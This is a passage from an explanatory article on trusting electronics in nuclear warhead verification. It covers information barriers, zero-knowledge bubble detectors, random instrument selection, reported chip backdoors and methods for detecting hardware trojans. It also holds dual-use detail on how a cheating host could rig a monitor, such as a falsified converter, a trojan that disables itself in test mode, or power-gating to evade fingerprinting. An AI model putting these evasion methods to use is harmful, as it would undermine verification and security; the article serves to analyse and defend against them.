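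The device takes about 50 microseconds to process each pulse and cannot record another during that time. At 2,000 pulses per second, a typical rate one metre from a warhead, this affects about 9.5% of them. The measurement ends after 262,144 counts (2^18), which takes 131 seconds at that rate. Kütt and Glaser give the time as two to three minutes to allow for slower rates.

Welding rods that contain thorium surround the crystal and emit gamma rays of a known energy, 2,614 keV. The program finds their peak and stretches or shrinks the spectrum until it falls in channel 226. Each channel then covers about 11.6 keV, so the 662 keV gamma rays from caesium-137 appear near channel 57. Finally, the program merges the channels into twelve wide energy bins and compares them with the template:

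χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

M is the measured count in a bin, T is the template's count, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. Suppose the template has 20,000 counts in one bin. Chance alone typically moves the measured count by about 141 (the square root of 20,000), which adds 1 to the total. An excess of 1%, or 200 counts, adds 2 and is easy to mistake for chance. An excess of 5%, or 1,000 counts, adds 50.

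A perfect match scores about 11 on average. Glaser, Barak and colleagues calculate that it scores more than 30 only about once in 1,000 measurements, so a limit of 30 would rarely reject a genuine item. Real warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture, which would raise the scores, so the parties would have to negotiate the limit.

The program is about 4,000 bytes long, and its calculations need less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory, so a reviewer could read every instruction. This helps because even short programs can deceive. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to write malicious code that looks innocent, used the software of an imaginary information barrier as its subject.

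### What the tests of IBX II found

Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources. Cobalt-60 represented a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added represented a fake. They measured each 150 times and set the limit arbitrarily at 100. The scores of the genuine and fake items did not overlap. The device's energy resolution was essentially the same as that of a modern commercial detector, so the old processor did not make the measurement less precise.

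There is less evidence from nuclear material. Glaser, Barak and colleagues used the same method, with twelve bins, to analyse 100 measurements they had made of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball at a US government facility in 2017. Every score was well below 30. For the measuring system, they cite a description of the earlier IBX, so the result seems to support the comparison method more than the Apple's electronics. They report no comparable test on a plutonium object of the wrong size or shape, which a cheating host would be more likely to present than a cobalt source with added caesium.

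One limitation of the formula is that χ² compares only the shape of the spectrum, not its strength, because every measurement stops at the same number of counts. A weaker object with the same spectrum would take longer to reach 262,144 counts. The thorium rods offer some protection, since they would supply a larger share of the counts when the object is weak and so distort the shape. The measuring time would also be a clue, but Glaser, Barak and colleagues suggest that the device could hide it from the inspector by waiting for an agreed period before showing the result.

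### What the age of the processor does not guarantee

The historical argument is convincing about the original manufacturer, but that is not the party an inspector suspects. Western Design Center still makes the 6502, so a new chip can be legitimate, and a forged one can look just like an old one from the outside. The original silicon measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, with features about 8 micrometres wide. A 65 nm process could fit tens of millions of transistors in the same area. A forger could put a copy of the 6502 in a small corner and use the rest for a second processor, memory and a trigger. The chip would run old software normally at 1 MHz, but neither of Kütt and Glaser's reasons for trusting the 6502 would apply to it.

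Kütt and Glaser, aware of the problem, planned to compare chips with the known circuit using X-ray microscopy, and they suggest that confirming a chip's age or provenance might be enough. Comparing images is much easier with 4,237 large transistors than with billions of tiny ones, but a doping change would leave the transistors and wires looking the same. Relying on provenance has the same main difficulty as relying on accredited suppliers, because the inspector has to believe somebody's account of where the chip has been.

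The rest of the instrument is not covered by the argument at all. The converter is a commercial chip, the AD1674, and the high-voltage supply is a ready-made module from the Italian company CAEN. Kütt and Glaser chose the module mainly for safety and say it would be easy to replace with separate parts. They make no similar suggestion for the converter, which matters more. Every pulse passes through it, and the host already knows what a real warhead's spectrum looks like. A rigged converter could discard the true pulse heights and output numbers in the proportions of that spectrum. The 6502 would then correctly calculate that the numbers match the template. (Attacks on sensors and converters are a subject in their own right.)

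A host would also want to be sure that nobody could turn on features that are useful in a laboratory when the instrument is near a warhead. The prototype described in *Vintage Verification* (Glaser and Kutt, 2018), for example, has a demonstration mode that displays the spectrum and the χ² value, and it can save spectra to a floppy disk.

In a 2020 paper, Glaser, Barak and colleagues moved the secret template from the electronics to a punched card. The card holds 512 bits: 288 for the twelve bin values, 208 that the host fills as it likes, and 16 for detecting reading errors. The device reads the card and displays a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the card's contents. If the hash is the same at every inspection, the host has not changed the template. The parties can also lay a mask with holes over the card to reveal chosen bits, such as the count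 in the bin containing the thorium peak.

This gives the inspector something physical to examine, and the host can put the card away after each use. But the inspection device calculates the hash, so a rigged device could display the expected hash whatever the card contained. The paper says a method based on the card's physical properties would be better.

### Detectors without electronics

A more radical way to avoid suspect chips is to measure without them. Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their protocol sends a beam of neutrons through an object onto an array of bubble detectors. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, which records the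 result without electronics.

Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector a starting number of bubbles. Suppose an exposure with no object in the way produces 5,000 bubbles, and only 1,500 appear behind a thick part of the warhead. The host starts that detector with 3,500. A genuine warhead adds 1,500 and brings the total to 5,000. The same happens at every other position, so the final image is uniform apart from random variation and shows nothing of the warhead's design. If the host has removed material and 1,750 bubbles appear instead, the total is 5,250. The excess of 250 is detectable because random variation is only about 71 bubbles.

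A cheating host could prepare a false starting pattern to match a fake warhead, so the inspector decides at the last moment which array to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. A host who has prepared one false pattern for one fake has a 50% chance of guessing the arrangement once, and a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of guessing it five times in a row. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%, slightly below the roughly 97% these odds imply.

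Experiments with blocks of steel and aluminium have since shown that the basic method works on simple shapes. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia were more doubtful about using it on warheads. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they object that the comparison shows only that the objects are the same, so identical empty containers would all pass. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that is certainly genuine. This design needs it at every inspection, whereas TRIS needs it only once.

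They also found that mistakes could reveal secrets. If the object is slightly out of position, the edges of its parts show up in the image. If the neutron source fails to start, the inspector sees the host's starting pattern and can easily work out the warhead's profile from it. Demonstrating that the system rejects a fake would leak information in the same way, yet an inspector would want that demonstration before trusting a pass. Counting all the bubbles regardless of position would reduce the leak, but the group was not sure this would eliminate it. Repeating the test is also slow, because a single measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

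Marleau and colleagues add that counting the bubbles without a computer may be difficult, so the last step could still require electronics. However, they like letting the inspector choose late, and point out that this would work with other kinds of detector.

More recent work keeps the electronics but removes everything programmable. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes what it calls the first complete measuring chain of this kind with no digital logic or built-in software in the signal path. The chain's circuits select neutrons by their time of flight, which depends on their energy, filter the resulting pulses by height and count them. According to the paper, this design eliminates the need to authenticate digital hardware anywhere in the chain.

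That claim is reasonable for digital hardware, but trojans can also be analog, like A2's trigger or Wang and colleagues' sensor trojans. The inspector would still have to compare the circuit with its plans, though this should be much easier if the circuit is made of separate parts large enough to see and measure.

The 2026 paper cites a study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines the zero-knowledge approach with deep learning. A third nuclear power's interest is encouraging, but if the instrument had to run a neural network, the two sides would again depend on a computation that neither could easily examine.

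### Choosing instruments at random

Random selection avoids the dispute over who handles the instrument last, and it works with any kind of detector. In the version that MacArthur, Hauck and Thron describe, the two parties design the instrument together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. The inspector can take apart the copies that leave, because they have never been near a warhead and so contain no secrets. The copy that measures the warhead can stay with the host.

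Suppose the host delivers 20 units and has rigged one of them. The inspector takes 10 at random, destroys them in the course of examining them, and uses one of the other 10. If examination always finds a trojan, the rigged unit goes undetected half the time, and the inspector then has a 1 in 10 chance of using it:

10/20 × 1/10 = 1/20 = 5%

There is also a 50% chance that the inspector finds the trojan and exposes the host. In the remaining 45% of cases, the rigged unit stays among the spares. A host with a lot to lose from exposure would probably not take that risk.

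The 5% would be the same if the inspector examined no units at all, because a random choice from 20 picks the single rigged unit one time in 20. The purpose of the examination is to stop the host from rigging more of them. If the host rigs k units, its chance of success is the probability that all 10 examined units are clean, multiplied by the probability that the unit in use is one of the k:

[C(20 − k, 10) / C(20, 10)] × k/10

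C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 units from n. The host does best by rigging only one unit, which succeeds 5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for two and 3.2% for three. If the inspector examined only one unit, the host could rig half the units and succeed 26% of the time. The inspector needs to examine at least ten to keep the host's best chance down to 5%.

These figures depend heavily on whether examination finds trojans. If it never does, the host can rig all 20 units and always succeed. If each examination had an independent 10% chance of finding the trojan, all 10 rigged units would pass 35% of the time (0.9^10). The true chance may be higher, because the units are identical and a method that misses a trojan in one will probably miss it in the rest.

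Cost also matters, because the method uses up instruments. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of the IBX II design at about $250, so 20 units would cost roughly $5,000, perhaps plus the cost of detectors, which is a trivial amount for a treaty. For larger systems, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues suggest building the instrument from modules and selecting those individually. They argue that small size has become more important than simplicity, because an inspector with enough time can take even a complicated module apart at home. If the modules are too small, however, they become hard to track.

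The inspector also has to know that the unit in use has not changed since it was selected. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn that random selection exchanges one problem for another, though people often treat it as a panacea. The inspector gains time and privacy for the examination, but has to protect the chosen unit in a building that the host controls, perhaps far inside the host's country. Seals and locks are the usual protection, but Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most of them without leaving a trace. If they are right, the inspector would have to keep the chosen unit in sight from selection until the measurement ends.

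## Whether anyone has planted a trojan in a real chip

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there were "no reported hardware Trojans in practice yet". As of October 2026, there still appear to be no reported cases of a foundry adding one. Researchers have found hidden access in commercial chips, but the evidence in those cases suggests that the designers put it there.

Recent research offers indirect support. Researchers who study hardware trojans still have to build their own test samples, without the samples from real attacks that computer virus researchers can use. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes the public test collections as hand-crafted and much smaller than industrial chips, and offers a method of generating larger examples. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware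 Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) generates trojans by altering standard cells. When North Dakota State University announced a new class of trojan in May, its press release (NDSU, 2026) mentioned the compromise of chips at the factory only as a "what if".

Ben Levine of Rambus, which sells chip security, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that to his knowledge nobody had found a hardware trojan in the field. He might not have heard of one that a government found and kept secret.

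### Hidden access in the Actel ProASIC3

The best-documented case of hidden access in a chip with military uses dates from 2012. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) examined the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array from the American company Actel, by then part of Microsemi. Actel told customers that nobody could read a design out of a programmed chip through JTAG (the standard port for testing chips) or by any other method.

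Skorobogatov and Woods used Actel's own design software to learn which commands the port normally accepts. They then tried the remaining commands and found many that the chip also used, including one that required a 128-bit key. They found the key by guessing and measuring the chip's power use, which changes very slightly when a guess is correct. With an ordinary oscilloscope, they would have seen a difference only after getting 32 consecutive bits right. At about 15 seconds per attempt, 2^32 attempts would take around 2,000 years. With more sensitive equipment of their own, they needed about a day. The key let them read the customer's design and rewrite memory that had been locked at the factory.

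They argue that this was deliberate. The circuit that checks the key has the same strong protection against power measurements as the one that checks the customer's own passkey. Files in Actel's design software refer to the feature, and every other Actel product they analysed had it too. This evidence suggests that Actel's designers added it. If so, it was also in the layout file, so comparing the silicon with that file would not have exposed it.

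Microsemi denied that the chip had a backdoor. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said the key opened an internal test facility, which it disabled in all the devices it shipped. It also said that only someone with the customer's passcode could enter the facility on a chip the customer had programmed. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 fpga 'backdoor' claim* adds that the company could not verify the findings because the researchers had not been in contact. The two sides talked later, and Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi then confirmed he had found the factory test interface.

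Both sides therefore agree that the interface exists but disagree about what it allows. Errata Security (2012), a blog that criticised both, objected that Microsemi had ignored the central point, that the researchers had read back a design even though the company said this was impossible. The blog suggested that a default key unknown to customers might explain both accounts. That seems plausible. An owner whose design has leaked may not care whether the maker intended the access for testing or for spying.

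An early draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012, and many websites reported that China had put a backdoor in an American military chip. Skorobogatov says that he and Woods never claimed this. The misunderstanding is not surprising, because a letter he had sent to government officials described the chip as "manufactured in China" and the backdoor as "inserted by the manufacturer". The letter also asked for funding to test more chips, so the researchers stood to gain from a dramatic result, though this does not undermine their measurements.

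### A key shared by millions of door cards

Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes chips for contactless cards, such as those that open hotel doors. Its FM11RF08S, released in 2020, is compatible with MIFARE Classic, an older, widely used design from the Dutch company NXP. The customer sets secret keys for each sector of the card's memory.

Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, sent an FM11RF08S card commands outside the normal set and found one that accepted an unknown key. He had just worked out how to recover a key that a customer reuses in at least three sectors, and the method also worked on the unknown key because it was the same in every sector. The key was also the same in every FM11RF08S card, so anyone who knows it can recover all of a card's other keys after a few minutes with the card. Quarkslab (2024), the security company where Teuwen works, found these chips in hotels in the United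 States, Europe and India.

A second key opened Fudan's previous chip, several of its other products, and some old cards from NXP and the German company Infineon. A key that works on three companies' chips suggests that the designs have a common origin, and tampering at one foundry would not easily explain it. The practical damage was limited because researchers had broken MIFARE Classic's encryption years earlier, as Quarkslab acknowledges.

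The case is better evidence of how long hidden access can last. Fudan had published a specification for the older chip by 2008, so its hidden command may have gone unreported for 16 years, in a cheap product that hobbyists and researchers had studied closely. Both this command and Actel's were relatively easy to find, since anyone with a card or a chip could send commands and watch the response. If a trojan in a radiation monitor responded only to a particular pattern of gamma rays, a researcher would have no such starting point.

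### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added grain-sized chips to server circuit boards from Supermicro, a Californian company. In the passage reproduced by HSToday, an unnamed official said the operation had affected almost 30 companies, and three senior Apple insiders said their company had found malicious chips in 2015. Bloomberg cited 17 interviews with people in government and at the companies, according to Dark Reading's *Bloomberg Hardware Hacking Story Faces Fierce Backlash From Apple & DHS*.

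Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* quotes Amazon as saying that it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in the Supermicro boards it used. According to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018), Apple's head of information security told Congress that the company's tools constantly looked for the kind of outgoing traffic such chips would produce, and that "Nothing was ever found". The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. The American statement, which Dark Reading describes as a flat denial, does not mention any investigation by the department, so it adds less than the companies' own denials.

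Bloomberg stood by the story and published a sequel in February 2021. Fortune (2021) still described the original as "widely disputed". Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one would already have appeared. This objection is strong because an extra part on a board is visible and thousands of customers could have looked for it, but it would not apply to a trojan inside a chip. Even if Bloomberg was right, the parts it described were added during assembly, and no foundry was involved.

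### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sells in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. In its notice, quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator attributed the claim that Nvidia has such technology to unnamed American AI experts. It also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips.

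Nvidia told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CTV News, that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August, the company repeated this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued against proposals to require such features.

The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but its notice did not describe any examination of an H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true, so the exchange is poor evidence either way. It also took place about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, when both countries had commercial and political reasons to care about the chip's reputation. The accusation was about features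 Nvidia might have designed, not tampering by a foundry.

### Why an attacker might not bother

Doubters mainly argue that an attacker who wants information from a computer has easier options than planting a hardware trojan, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or replacing the built-in software. These methods can work within days, and the attacker can stop using them if the target becomes suspicious. A software flaw also looks like an honest mistake. Schneier similarly says there are easier, more effective and less obvious ways to add a backdoor to network equipment.

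Altering a chip at a foundry is slow, and the attacker has to commit to a design months before the chips reach anyone. Skorobogatov and Woods warn that owners cannot patch a backdoor in silicon, but the attacker cannot correct a mistake or remove the evidence either. For an attacker who insists on hardware, it is much easier to insert a trojan in a licensed block or in design code than at a foundry, according to a specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*. A foundry also depends on the trust of many customers. If one of them proved that the foundry had altered a design, the others would have good reason to leave, and the loss could far exceed the value of whatever the trojan had collected.

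These arguments make it unlikely that foundries plant trojans routinely, but they are less convincing about a single employee. According to EEJournal, Perez and Pagliarini's team at Tallinn University of Technology assumed that an attacker had bribed or coerced someone at the foundry. Concern for the foundry's reputation would do little to restrain a person who needs money or fears for a relative.

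A state might also value a trojan it can use only once. Switching off an opponent's radar on the first day of a war could be worth more than years of intelligence, and by then the foundry's lost sales might not matter much. The cheaper methods also work less well on some targets. A measuring instrument that has no network connection and runs a short program both sides have read offers few software flaws to exploit, so a host who wanted to cheat would have more reason to alter the hardware.

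### How much silence proves

Those who take the threat seriously also argue that a good trojan would not be found, so the lack of confirmed cases means little. On its own, someone could use this argument to defend any belief about hidden trojans. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, can show how much the lack of confirmed cases should count.

Let π be the probability someone would have given, before looking at the public record, that a trojan has been planted at a foundry at least once. Let s be the chance that the public would have heard about it by now if it had. Ignoring false reports, the probability after hearing nothing is:

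π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

This is the formula used earlier for a batch of chips with clean records. The public hears about a trojan only if somebody finds it and then publishes the finding. If the chance of discovery is 10%, and half of all discoverers would publish, s is 5%. The table shows the result for several starting beliefs:

| Belief before | After silence, s = 5% | After silence, s = 50% | After silence, s = 90% |
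|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

At s = 5%, a person who started at 20% should still be at about 19%. The doubter who started at 1% and the worrier who started at 50% will hardly move either, which may be why the dispute has lasted so long. Nobody knows what s is, but Fudan's older key may have gone unreported for 16 years, which suggests that s is not close to 100%.

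The lack of public cases is much stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a single trojan. If each trojan has an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stay secret is 95% for one trojan, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 100. In practice, the chances are not independent, because one discovery would prompt people to look for others and one weak detection method could miss them all. Even so, the record is much more consistent with no foundry trojans or a handful than with hundreds.

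### What would change the estimate

A planned search would be more informative than waiting for someone to find a trojan by accident. Suppose examiners chose chip designs at random, compared the silicon with trustworthy layout files, and used a method known to catch 90% of trojans. If 1% of designs contained a trojan, a search of 330 designs would find none only about 5% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. For evidence on detection rates, Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2023 study that tested four generations of chips. A random sample could still miss an attacker who alters only one customer's order, so the search should include chips made for weapons and inspection equipment.

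The most convincing evidence of a planted trojan would be a chip containing a circuit that is absent from the layout file the foundry received, confirmed by a second laboratory on another sample. If such evidence were 100 times as likely to appear when someone has planted a trojan in a real chip as when no one has, it would raise a 20% belief that someone has to 96%. The Supermicro story relied on interviews, and outsiders never had a board to examine. Outsiders could examine the Actel chip, but without the layout file they could not show directly who had added the feature.

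An inspector also needs a different starting estimate of the probability of tampering from someone judging the whole industry. The chance that some foundry has at some point altered a chip is a poor guide to whether a particular host has rigged a particular monitor. People have rigged fuel pumps to gain a few cents a litre, and a host has a stronger motive because cheating could let it hide a warhead.

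## Whether electrical tests can find a dormant trojan

Before relying on a monitor, an inspector can run electrical tests, which leave the chip intact. A functional test finds a trojan only by triggering it, but a side-channel test, such as a power measurement, may reveal one that is still dormant.

### Setting off a trigger by chance

Suppose a trojan in the radiation monitor compares 64 wires with a secret value and acts only when all 64 match. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who applies a billion random inputs a second for about twelve days makes 10^15 attempts, and the chance that one of them matches is

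10^15 / 2^64 ≈ 0.000054

or about 1 in 18,000. Reaching an even chance would take about 400 years. If the trigger compared only 32 wires, the same equipment could make as many attempts as there are possible values in about four seconds. Each extra wire doubles the tester's work, while the attacker needs only one more small gate.

Most instruments also allow far fewer than a billion tests a second. A trigger could wait for eight consecutive pulses with particular heights, each one of 256 possible values, which again makes 64 bits. At 2,000 pulses per second, a radioactive source would take almost 16,000 years to supply 10^15 pulses. The tester could disconnect the sensor and feed numbers to the processor much faster, but that would bypass any trojan in the amplifier or converter.

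### Aiming tests at rare signals

Most research assumes a less demanding trigger, which fires when a few internal signals take unusual values at the same time. A tester who has the netlist can target such signals, but there are too many combinations to try them all. In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues count about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals in a circuit of just 451 gates. Each trigger can be paired with a payload in many different places, which brings the number of possible trojans to about 100 billion.

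The MERO method starts from the trojan-free netlist and a large set of random input patterns. It simulates the circuit to find the signals that take one of their two values in no more than 20% of patterns. MERO ranks the patterns by how many of these rare values each one produces, then flips the bits of each pattern one at a time and keeps each flip that produces more rare values. It stops when every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times, usually 1,000.

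The more often each signal takes its rare value, the more likely it is that several do so together. If a trigger needs q independent signals, and signal i takes its rare value with probability p_i, the expected number of times it fires during the test is

S = c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

where c is at least 1 and depends on the test set. With c = 1, N = 1,000 and every probability at 20%, a trigger that needs two signals should fire 200 times. One that needs four should fire 8 times, and one that needs eight only 0.01 times. An attacker who found four signals with probabilities of 1% would bring the figure down to 0.001.

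Chakraborty and colleagues simulated random trojans in eight circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 signals each. They compared MERO with random patterns and with standard factory tests, which look for signals stuck at 0 or 1. The table gives the average percentages of triggers that fired and of trojans that produced a visible error.

| Test set | Two signals: fired | Two signals: detected | Four signals: fired | Four signals: detected |
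|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard factory tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Some triggers fired undetected because the wrong value never reached an output. MERO's main advantage over random testing was that it needed 85% fewer patterns on average. Random patterns detected more of the four-signal trojans in three of the eight circuits. They did so well partly because a value that a signal takes 20% of the time is not very rare.

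MERO did not scale well to larger circuits. *DETERRENT* (2022), a paper on generating tests with reinforcement learning, reports that MERO activated only 0.2% of triggers in a MIPS processor. A later method, TARMAC, searches for groups of rare signals that can all take their rare values at once. It outperforms MERO by a factor of 71 on average, but its results depend on which groups it happens to sample.

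An attacker may also be able to design a trojan that detects when it is being tested. For circuits with memory, Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that the tester can load and read every flip-flop through a "scan chain", a feature that makes factory testing easier. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, repeats a 2008 warning that a trojan can disable itself whenever the chip's test mode is on. The tester would then have to use the chip's ordinary inputs, which give much less control over its internal signals.

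### Long sequences and analog triggers

A trigger that counts rare events is harder to set off than one that needs a single event. Chakraborty and colleagues tried counters with up to 32 states. In the circuit where the counters made the most difference, MERO's detection rate fell from 92% to 77%, and the rate for random patterns fell from 89% to 47%.

These counters are much smaller than the 48-bit counter in the earlier example, which needs about 33 days to finish counting. MERO's test sets averaged about 14,500 patterns, which would take less than a thousandth of a second to run on that chip. Better patterns would not make this counter finish sooner, because it depends only on elapsed time.

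Chakraborty and colleagues excluded analog triggers from their study. A MERO test might set A2's trigger wire to its rare value 1,000 times, but A2's capacitor would leak its charge between occurrences unless they came close together. A tester who knew about A2 could instead write a short loop for each rarely used signal to switch it rapidly, then check whether the processor had entered supervisor mode. This should expose the one-stage version, which needs only about seven switches. It could miss a variant that needs two signals in alternation or works only in the cold. Nobody tried such a test on the A2 chips, so it is unclear how well A2 would evade functional tests designed to find it.

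### Testing an off-the-shelf processor

MERO needs a netlist, which the buyer of an off-the-shelf processor does not have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) instead study an open-source processor that accepts the same instructions. They run ordinary programs on it in simulation and note which signals rarely change. Software traces each of these signals back through the design code, and a language model describes the event that makes it change, such as a memory access at a badly aligned address. The model then writes a program to cause that event. If the program fails to compile, runs for too long or does not cause the event, the model receives the error and tries again. The tester can then run the successful programs on other processors, because many rare events depend on the instruction set and not on a particular company's implementation.

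Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. Given only the manual and a brief description of the event, the model wrote programs that caused 24% of the rare events in the part of the processor that fetches instructions. After they converted the instruction tables to a structured format and fed errors back to the model, the figure rose to 47%. Fetch events remained difficult to cause because filling and emptying a memory cache takes long programs with many distant jumps, and the model wrote short loops.

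The team then ran the programs on two other processors. The OpenRISC Marocchino has the same instruction set as the reference processor but a different internal design, and the PicoRV32 uses a different instruction set with a similar design philosophy. For signals with a rarity score of 5% or less, the programs caused 253 of 304 events on the Marocchino (83%) and 86 of 101 on the PicoRV32 (85%). Combinations of events, which stand in for more complex triggers, occurred in about 60% of cases in the fetch unit and nearly 100% in the units that decode instructions and do arithmetic.

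This result is promising for buyers, but it measures whether triggers fire, not whether trojans are detected. In the MERO experiments, about a tenth of four-signal trojans fired without producing a visible error. Both target processors were open-source designs running in simulation, so the researchers could see every internal signal. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip would see only its outputs and could not tell which events had occurred. Hasan and colleagues also left out signals that never changed while the reference processor ran ordinary programs, and an attacker might use those signals to build a trigger.

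### Fingerprints from chips that are later destroyed

A side-channel test can look for a trojan without firing its trigger. In 2007, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. The examiner runs a fixed set of tests on a few chips from a batch and records their power use, then strips those chips down layer by layer and compares them with the original masks. If they are clean, their measurements serve as a "fingerprint" of a clean chip, and the examiner can check the remaining chips against it without damaging them.

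According to UNM, the team simulated encryption circuits with trojans that made up 10% to 0.01% of the chip. They reported detecting trojans about 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. The main difficulty was process variation, the small differences between chips made from the same masks, which they simulated at 2%, 5% and 7.5%.

What matters is the size of the trojan's signal, Δ, compared with the ordinary spread between clean chips, σ:

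d = Δ / σ

Suppose clean chips draw 10 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, or 500 microwatts. A trojan that adds 10 microwatts gives d = 0.02. A test that rejects every chip more than three standard deviations above the average would reject about 0.14% of clean chips and nearly the same percentage of altered ones. Repeating the measurement reduces equipment error but not the differences between chips.

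Fingerprinting improves on this by using the pattern across many tests. A chip with slightly faster transistors tends to draw more power in all of them, while a trojan may add power in only some. The 2007 method searches for combinations of measurements that vary little among clean chips. If such a combination reduced the spread from 500 microwatts to 2, the same trojan would give d = 5, and the three-standard-deviation rule would catch about 98% of altered chips.

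Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, apply a similar idea to the time signals take to cross the chip. According to UNM, they simulated an encryption circuit with 64 outputs and 163 test patterns, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. They reduced these to a few dimensions and drew a boundary around the clean chips for each output. Their trojans occupied 0.13% and 0.76% of the circuit's area, much larger relative to the chip than A2's trigger.

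Detection has also been tested on real chips. In a 2010 experiment described by UNM, Aarestad and colleagues used 45 chips made in a 65 nm process. Each chip contained circuits that could imitate a trojan by drawing extra current at a chosen place, and the team measured the supply current at four connections. A trojan close to one connection draws more of its current through that one, so comparing the four can reveal it even when the total looks normal. The team used special circuits under each connection to correct for differences in the wiring, which increased the number of trojans they detected.

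The imitation trojans drew between 8 and 62 microamps. At the chip's 0.9-volt supply, even the smallest would use roughly 7 microwatts, about 14 times what the larger A2 trigger uses during an attack. The researchers also had an ideal reference, because they could measure the same chips with the trojans switched off.

An examiner can improve these methods by choosing inputs that create activity in a suspected trojan without fully triggering it. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra describe a test generator for this purpose in *MERS*. An attacker can counter them by cutting the trojan off from the power supply while it waits. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan built such a trojan and showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant.

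The trojan's transistors remain in the chip when the power is cut, so a different measurement might still reveal them. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues transmit a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection, which varies with the chip's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). The impedance changes as the transistors switch. The researchers report that, in experiments, this method detected small changes to a circuit from outside the chip.

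### When every chip carries the trojan

If an attacker altered the masks, the reference chips carry the trojan too. Unless the destructive examination finds the trojan, its power use becomes part of the fingerprint, and all the other chips match that fingerprint. A reference chip from another factory would not solve the problem. *LASCA* (2020), a study of delay measurements, explains that manufacturing processes differ too much between foundries for such a comparison.

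*Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) points out that process variation can hide a very small trojan even when a chip is compared directly with a clean reference chip. One alternative is self-referencing, which compares different measurements of the same chip. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Referencing* because process variation can easily mask a trojan's effect on the supply current.

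For example, an examiner could return the monitor's known circuits to the same state and run the same inputs again. A clean chip should draw the same current both times, apart from measurement noise. If a hidden counter has kept counting between runs, different bits will flip and the current will differ slightly. This test works even if every chip has the counter, but it would not reveal a trigger without memory, such as the 64-wire comparison.

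An examiner with a trustworthy design can also compare the chips with a simulation. UNM describes a 2016 method by Ismari and colleagues that averages each delay over many chips. Random differences between chips tend to cancel out, while a trojan present in every chip shifts the average. The timing circuit has a resolution of about 25 picoseconds, but A2 adds a delay of only about one. Averaging can reveal shifts smaller than the resolution, but the simulation would also have to be accurate to about a picosecond. *LASCA* also needs no golden chip. It finds delays by raising the clock speed until signals arrive too late, and it uses the results to train a model of how the chip should behave.

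An inspector who selects 10 of a host's 20 monitors to dismantle could add fingerprinting with little extra work. The inspector would measure all 20 before any of them went near a warhead, dismantle the 10, and compare their measurements with those of the monitor in use. This would help against a host who had rigged one or two units, but not against one who had rigged all 20 in the same way.

### Detectors that read the netlist

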